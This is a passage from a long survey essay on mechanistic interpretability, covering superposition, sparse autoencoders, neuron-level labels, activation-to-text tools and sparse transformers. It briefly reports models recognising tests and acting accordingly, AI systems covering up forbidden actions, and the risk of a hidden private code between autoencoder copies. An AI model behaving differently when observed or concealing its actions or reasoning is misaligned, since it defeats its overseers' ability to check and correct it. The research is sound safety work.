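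Researchers then turned to combinations of neurons. The activity of a thousand neurons is a list of a thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a set of neurons that are active together in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction and adds the directions up when several features are present:

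x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activity, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. Early evidence came from models that turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave a result close to the list for "queen".

The hypothesis is about how networks store information, and the calculation from one layer to the next is still nonlinear. If the hypothesis is true, a weighted sum of neurons' activity is enough to detect a feature, and adding a direction to that activity is enough to insert one. Researchers call these techniques linear probing and steering.

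### Three features in two neurons

Directions also allow a network to store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a network has to record whether a text is about football, cooking or law, but has only two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative. The blog post *the shape of thoughts* describes the solution, which is to use three directions 120 degrees apart:

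| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read off a topic, the next layer multiplies the activity of each neuron by that topic's number in the table, adds the two results and applies ReLU:

| Topics in the text | Activity | Football | Cooking | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
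| Football and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single topic comes out perfectly, two come out at half strength, and three cancel out. This matters little if the topics are rare. If each one appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any of these topics have more than one. In a larger network with 4,096 neurons, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 1/2 in this example.

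Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it responds to all three topics. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a network with three neurons for three topics could also spread each topic over all of them, even though it had enough neurons to give each topic its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network uses superposition, researchers see only the activity of the neurons and have to work out the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activity with a few features from a long list. It computes

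f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where f contains the strengths of the features, x̂ is the reconstructed activity, and the columns of D are the directions, each with length 1. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

This is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. In the example above, the activity (1, 0) could mean football with strength 1. It could also mean football with strength 2, cooking with strength 1 and law with strength 1, because these add up to the same two numbers. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so the total is lower for the right one.

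The penalty also causes errors. With λ = 0.1, the strength that minimizes the total loss for football is 0.95 rather than 1, because lowering the strength slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Newer designs avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Another error is harder to remove. Football and cooking together produce the activity (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. A sparse autoencoder with room for a fourth feature could therefore add "football and cooking" to its list to reduce the penalty by λ, even if the network never treats the pair as a unit.

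Still, in 2024 Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified this feature enough, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that people had missed when looking at single neurons. But sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also score well on the usual overall measures, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

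### Days of the week in a circle

Some features need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a line. Seven separate directions could record which day it is, but not that Monday comes just after Sunday. When the researchers moved a day to a different point on the circle while a model worked out questions such as which day is two days after Monday, the model's answers changed to match.

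That shows the model uses the circle, though perhaps only to record which day the question mentions. Feucht and colleagues later found that a model can represent months in a circle and still do the addition elsewhere.

The circle contradicts only a strict version of the hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction. It lies in a plane, so two weighted sums are enough to find a position on it. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception in 2024. They trained tiny recurrent networks to repeat a sequence, and some recorded an item's place in the sequence by the size of their activity instead of its direction. No weighted sum can separate the items in that case. It isn't known how common such features are in large language models.

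Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line as a curve through about six dimensions. A sparse autoencoder divides such a curve into many short stretches, with a feature for each. Each feature's label may be accurate ("about 40 characters so far"), but someone reading a list of the labels could easily miss that the features all belong to one counter.

### DeepMind's change of direction

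The reconstructions were also worse than they seemed. Researchers often measured how much a model's error rose when they replaced a layer's activity with its reconstruction, and compared that with the rise when they deleted the activity. Suppose the error is normally 2, rises to 10 when the activity is deleted, and rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has then "recovered" 95% of the performance, but a model with an error of 2.4 may be far weaker than one with an error of 2.

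Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested converting the damage into training computation. With the best sparse autoencoder at a single layer, a model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao, who had built large sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed too, but warned that the conversion is hard to do accurately. He guessed the tool could still be useful.

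His team tested this guess on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and published the results in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from their training data. Probes that used a few features from a sparse autoencoder did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity also did worse than probes trained on the original activity, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

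Other groups had similar results. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap verse on a Stanford University site, mocks sparse autoencoders for losing to simple baselines on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and steer concepts. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further, calling the whole search for mechanisms misguided. Yet Anthropic researchers still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* (June 2026). The tests compared methods for finding things researchers could already name and had examples of, whereas a sparse autoencoder can also find features that nobody thought to look for.

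In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose the ones where interpretability has an advantage, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. One of Nanda's reasons was that a plausible account of a network's features is easy to produce but hard to check, whereas researchers can directly test whether a method catches harmful requests.

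In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example that had influenced him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to suppress this awareness and checked whether the model behaved worse. The team could do this with a direction that had the right effect, without knowing how the model computed it.

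### Are the neurons already clean?

Researchers who moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders had assumed that neurons were too mixed up to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was wrong. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability tools company Goodfire, revisited the evidence from InceptionV1, which he had studied with Olah. In his view, the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share.

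The original case for superposition also relied on a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. The researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this mixture. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and that he never saw another circuit of this kind. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He finds 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas the original team could interpret almost none in the original network's last layer. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

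He gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

These figures depend heavily on how one counts. Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with the cut-off for weak activity and with what counts as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and he treats these as one thing with offshoots. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy" during training, then came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might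 call these responses unrelated, while someone determined to find a connection could probably find one for almost any pair. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence because it shows the order in which the meanings appeared.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the progress because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's figure is for explanations that predicted most of a neuron's activity, while Cammarata's is for neurons that seem to have one main job. An accurate label for that job can still predict the activity poorly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

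A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions a neuron's subject, such as Colorado for one of the neurons.

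A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activity, token by token, with values the second model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with a wrong description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, and the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

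They argue that strong activity matters most. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activity in the experts for each token, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. Going by the trend that Kaplan and colleagues measured, halving the training computation would raise the error by very roughly the same amount. The loss is noticeable, but much smaller than the one Bushnaq described for a sparse autoencoder at a single layer.

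A group that posts as inneratom-ai repeated this measurement on 23 open models. For each one, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, worked out how many neurons the model has to keep per token if its error may rise by at most 2.9%:

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
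| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (in Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%) but a larger number of them. Goodfire's 7.8% also left out a block of neurons that is active for every token. With this block included and all neurons ranked together, the same model needs 12%. These figures are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, but even if every label is right, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve more than a quarter of a million neurons.

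Another objection is that a label may work on the ordinary text researchers test but fail in unexpected situations. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations.

Cammarata's broader argument has independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, with no second network to train. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel.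 The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers picked neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons have much the same practical weakness that DeepMind found in sparse autoencoders, though they need no extra training.

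Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token, but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers, and about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers add to it, so the need to share space is much greater there. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could label the neurons one by one but would still have trouble tracing the information that passes between them. The curve detectors that sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1 suggest that even the neurons of an older network don't show everything it represents.

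### Translating activity into text

Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote sparse autoencoders, has also changed its priorities. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

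One reason to study a model's internals is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes its chain of thought less useful for catching problems. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was representing at the time.

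The team has had more success with tools that translate activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a list of activity values into a written description, and the other reconstructs the list from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original closely. The method works like a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of the list of features. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

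The training rewards a description when the second copy can recover the activity from it, whether or not the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a sentence about the weather stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly encourages faithful descriptions, though in their tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

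The Jacobian lens lists the words that a pattern of activity makes more likely. It averages over many contexts, some of which add noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work on a version that mostly discards those contexts and more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

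### From labels to an algorithm

While sparse autoencoders still looked like the answer to superposition, Anthropic raised the problem of how to get from understanding a model's pieces to understanding the whole. Labeling the pieces correctly isn't enough. In the XOR network, changing the second neuron's weight from −2 to −1 makes the network compute OR, although both neurons keep the same labels.

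Anyone can look up the missing weight in a network of two neurons, but Llama 3.1 8B has 459,000 neurons. Labeling each one in 15 words would produce enough text to fill about nine King James Bibles, and those labels would not cover the connections between neurons. Each neuron can affect every neuron in the layers after it, which makes about 100 billion pairs, and a neuron's effect can depend on which others are active.

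Researchers can avoid most of this by asking a narrow question, as Feucht and colleagues did when they traced addition to 28 neurons in that model. Labels alone could still have misled them, because the model's circle of months suggests the wrong algorithm. They needed experiments on the model's activity to find the right one.

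## Whether an able system must be too complicated to explain

Feucht and colleagues traced one skill of a language model to 28 neurons. Some researchers doubt that anyone could do the same for everything a large model does, however good the tools become. They think a system with so many abilities must be too complicated for a person to understand.

### The compression argument

Their reasoning usually rests on three premises:

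1. A system that copes with the real world needs a great deal of information about it, and most of this information can't be compressed.
2. A faithful explanation of the system has to contain that information.
3. People can take in only short explanations.

If all three are true, nobody can take in a faithful explanation of an able system.

Lillicrap and Kording use balloons to show how much of the world can't be compressed. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. At only a kilobyte per kind, that knowledge would take 30 megabytes, and Lillicrap and Kording think each kind could take megabytes.

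They make a similar point about Go, which has no counterpart to the three rules for noughts and crosses. Any small set of rules leaves out others that matter a great deal, so a player who relied on a short summary would play badly. The number of possible games doesn't explain this difference, because a game with endless ways to play can still have a simple winning strategy. In one such game, two players take turns placing equal coins on a round table without overlap, and the last player able to place a coin wins. The first player can always win by starting in the exact centre and then placing each coin directly opposite the other player's last one, whereas Go seems to have no such trick.

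Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model, people could probably have built a far smaller one in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in a picture, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

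A summary can keep the main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that it loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. These cases are often the dangerous ones. For example, "It looks for upright figures with two moving legs" might be a good summary of how a car recognises pedestrians, but it would be a very poor guide to how the car responds to someone in a wheelchair.

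The size of a file is weak evidence, though, because a network can be much larger than its task requires. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, but formulas involving five circles account for most of what it does. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly answer that a much smaller program for this task exists, as their argument predicts. Hinton's remark is better evidence, because people tried for decades to write rules for recognising objects, and their failure suggests that no short and complete set exists.

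### Rao's complexity gap theorem

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to state the argument mathematically. Rao treats a model as a function f, and an explanation as a second function g that gives similar outputs and is simple enough for people to understand. K(f) and K(g) are the description lengths of the two functions. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g differ on at least one input.

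The theorem is correct and follows almost directly from the definitions. If f and g never differed, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible. But the theorem only requires the explanation to be wrong about at least one input, which could be one in a trillion.

Rao also claims that every explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero, weighted by how often each input occurs. This is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose a model answers yes or no to two million possible inputs, but only the first million ever occur. It answers "no" to all of those, and its answers to the other million were fixed in advance by coin flips. The shortest program for this model is about a million bits long. The explanation "always no" takes only a few bits and is right for every input that occurs, so its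 average error is zero.

Rao's proof covers such cases but contains an error. Rao assumes that the simplified model, plus corrections to the answers that never come up, would be an impossibly short description of the full model. But in the example, the corrections alone take a million bits.

The example is artificial, but most possible inputs to a language model do not occur in practice. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will write. An explanation of how the model handles real text can leave them out. Rao's claim holds if there are finitely many inputs and each has some chance of occurring, but the average error can be as small as the chance of the rarest input. The error on a single input matters more when an attacker is looking for an input that makes the system fail.

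According to another of Rao's theorems, almost any explanation of a randomly picked function gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong if it is shorter than the full list of answers. Rao's calculation supports this only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list, and longer ones can do better. For example, a random yes-or-no function of 20 bits has about a million answers. Storing 60% of them takes about 630,000 bits. If the rest are guessed as "no", about half of the guesses are wrong, so the total error is about 20%. Random functions also have no pattern to explain, whereas Mingard and colleagues found that networks favour functions with short descriptions.

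Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for smooth functions. To support this, Rao divides the range of each input into small pieces and lists an output for every combination. With ten pieces per input, three inputs need 1,000 entries and 100 inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. Such a table is always sufficient but often unnecessary. For example, the average of 100 numbers is a smooth function of 100 inputs, but it can be explained in one sentence.

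### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A network may have a short description that doesn't help anyone understand it. Rerunning the training recipe with the same data and random seed (the number from which a computer generates the starting weights) recreates the network, at least on the same hardware and software, so the network's shortest description can't be much longer than the recipe, data and seed combined.

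For the network that adds modulo 113, this limit is very low. Its weights take up about 7 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. But a line of code can generate the training sums, so a program that recreates every weight could be about as short as the 24,000-bit program in the QR code. Nanda and colleagues had such a program from the start, but they learned nothing about circles from it.

AlphaZero is a more striking case because it learned Go without any human games. Its training program, the rules of the game and the random seeds are enough to recreate the trained system. An even shorter program would play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so no computer could finish the search.

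In the strict sense, then, knowledge of Go is highly compressible. Lillicrap and Kording's point about Go holds only if a compact description also has to be quick to use. Facts about balloons are different because they can't be calculated without data. A system can therefore be hard to explain because it contains too many independent facts, or because deriving its behaviour from a short rule takes an enormous amount of calculation.

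### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than carrying out every step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without following it day by day. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for finding how many steps the halving-and-tripling rule takes to reach 1.

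Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, applied this idea to training, using systems small enough to draw. One was a grid of black and white cells in which each position follows one of two fixed rules. He wanted an arrangement of rules that would make the pattern grown from a single black cell die out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly changed the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

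The program easily found solutions, but most had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. He compares them to a wall made from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation except that these stones happened to fit. Wolfram concludes that people shouldn't expect a general account of how trained systems work. He also thinks that forcing training to produce understandable systems would probably make them much less powerful.

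The experiment is informative, but it doesn't show that the task is irreducible. Wolfram notes that a person can solve the 50-step problem by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place, a solution that training doesn't usually produce. So training can produce a complicated solution even when a simple one exists.

To apply irreducibility to a particular network, someone would have to prove that no shortcut to its answers exists. Looking complicated is not proof, since the networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency until researchers relabelled the numbers. Many trained networks clearly have shortcuts of a kind, because smaller networks can imitate them with less arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers have compressed image-recognition networks to about 100,000 weights, but not readily any further, and that even the compressed versions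 are not readable.

The missing shortcut also has to matter for the question someone is asking. In the halving-and-tripling rule, tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so the next step is always a halving. This is true even for starting numbers whose total number of steps nobody can foresee. Wolfram calls such predictable features "pockets" of reducibility and expects every irreducible process to have some, though not necessarily ones that people care about.

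A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), argues that advanced AI will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems are, so studying its insides in detail won't let people reliably predict its behaviour. A commenter replied that nobody can foresee AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The post acknowledges that rough predictions are possible but suggests they will be narrow in scope. It also quotes ecologists who say that people can often explain a change in an ecosystem afterwards, even if they could not have predicted it. If AI is similar, investigators might still be able to explain a harmful decision after the event.

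### Leaving the facts where they are

The compression argument assumes that a faithful explanation must contain all the information in the system, and this is its weakest premise. A librarian can explain how to find any book without knowing what the books say. Similarly, if a network keeps its facts separate from the procedures that use them, people could explain the procedures without listing the facts. Legg's results on prediction are consistent with this, since a short program can learn a very long sequence by storing it. The 28 addition neurons are a modest real example, because the model uses the same ones for months, weekdays and hours.

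It isn't clear how far this separation goes. Judging a position in Go doesn't resemble looking up a fact, and nobody has shown that the skill splits into a small procedure and a large table. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be summarized as compactly as a gas can by its temperature and pressure, because each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. Krakauer and colleagues have a similar doubt about networks. Lillicrap and Kording do accept that a rough model of, say, how people control their eye movements could be useful, and that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

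Rao argues that an explanation covering a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one covering all of them. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why and what would reverse the decision. They don't need to know how the bank's model treats every other applicant.

Rare cases remain a problem because people may use a partial explanation outside the range where it works. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified parts that seemed to handle a particular task, but these parts performed worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, without first explaining each neuron. They point out that a model often behaves much the same after someone removes entire layers, so studying single parts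 may reveal little.

People also don't have to keep a whole explanation in mind at once. No programmer remembers all the code of a large operating system, but they can look up the part they need. At one bit per letter, the 12.5 trillion bits of Kimi K3's weights correspond to the text of about three million King James Bibles. Readers already use catalogues to find what they need in libraries of that size. A catalogue for a network would be useful only if the network's parts make sense separately, so it matters a great deal whether Cammarata is right that most neurons have one job.

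### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can also learn things that nobody has put into words. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase "we know more than we can tell" as a reason to doubt that AI reasoning can be spelled out. But chess players have always passed on much of this unspoken knowledge through examples.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The players received no stated rule because methods for generating explanations can themselves go wrong, according to the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through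 concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, by an average of about 22 percentage points. However, the final test used new puzzles, which may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's moves. Each player worked on only 36 or 48 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was three puzzles at most. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and describe a case where a player failed to learn.

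Still, the result suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge even though nobody has stated it as a rule. Learning from examples is less useful for checking a system, because a player who has absorbed an idea this way can make a better move but may not be able to say why it is better or when the idea would fail.

### Whether a readable alternative was ever available

Perhaps people could have built intelligent systems that are easier to explain than trained networks. Software engineers who need a secure program usually restrict how they write it from the start, because securing a finished program of unknown design is much harder. Some people in AI safety hoped to take the same approach to AI. After Cyc, few of them expected anyone to enter all the facts by hand. The more realistic hope was for a learning method that would store what it learned in a form people could read.

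In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that there is probably no equally able alternative to neural networks that is much easier to understand. 1a3orn attributes the difficulty mainly to what networks learn, rather than to their use of matrices. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so it would be hard to read whatever it was made of. A more brain-like machine, whose neurons fire at irregular times, would be even harder to read. If its connections were physical parts, even measuring their strengths could be a huge task.

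1a3orn also suggests that intelligence may require large numbers of simple connected units. Animals became smart by evolving more neurons, and AI researchers spent decades on other approaches with less success. 1a3orn acknowledges that this evidence isn't proof, since it covers only what evolution and researchers have found so far.

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, questions whether the alternatives to neural networks are as readable as they look. In a well-known diagram, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The words make the diagram seem clear, but the calculation would be the same if random letters replaced them. Someone would then have to work out what each variable stands for, as researchers have to do with neurons.

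One commenter thought this went too far, because size also affects how easy a model is to understand. A model with five unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than one with 5,000, though models with a trillion or a quadrillion are both unreadable. The commenter expected today's readable models to grow to billions of unlabelled parts if they ever matched general intelligence.

I see no reason to think that either argument settles how much the format contributes. Researchers can test this directly by training networks under different restrictions.

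### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left and each neuron had only a few connections.

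For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit (a set of parts and their connections) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head locates the position where the first neuron responded and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

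Another circuit detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model did make this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, so the explanation was useful beyond the network it came from.

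Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce this, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also had difficulty keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for more complex tasks still contain parts that serve several functions, and the researchers accept that able models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

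Drori (2026) repeated the work in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuits did not always match what the full model does. Drori made up a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Ordinary text would not teach a model to do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did it with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 parts.

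A search that removes thousands of parts can apparently create a mechanism by keeping only certain parts. In another test, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender, while many of the extracted circuits almost always chose the wrong one. Drori blames the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Drori set the removed parts to zero, and suspects that fixing them at their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, would have given larger but more faithful circuits.

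Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. More weights had reliable rules in the sparse models, but most still had no short rule that passed the test. Even a successful rule only describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

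Making an existing model readable would take less computing than training a new one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activity into that of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to reduce a finished model's attention connections through further training. The resulting circuits overlap only partly with the original ones, so explaining the new model doesn't fully explain the old one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a way to split the original model's weights into sparse parts without training a replacement.

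Restricting neuron activity may reduce a model's efficiency less than restricting its weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer stay active for any token. Short descriptions of its neurons predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate them, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing gives 50%. The ordinary model had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the more readable model used eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same.

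They also found circuits with a median of 12 neurons for individual predictions, but Drori's criticism may apply because they did this by setting all other neurons to zero. Children's stories with a small vocabulary also contain few of the many particular facts that the compression argument is about. A model that has learned little about the world should be easier to read under any theory, so the harder test is whether the tradeoff stays this small for a model that knows as much as Kimi K3.

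## Why it is hard to prove things about a trained network

Even if people can read a network's circuits, they may not know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Testing means running a system on some inputs and checking the results, while verification means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

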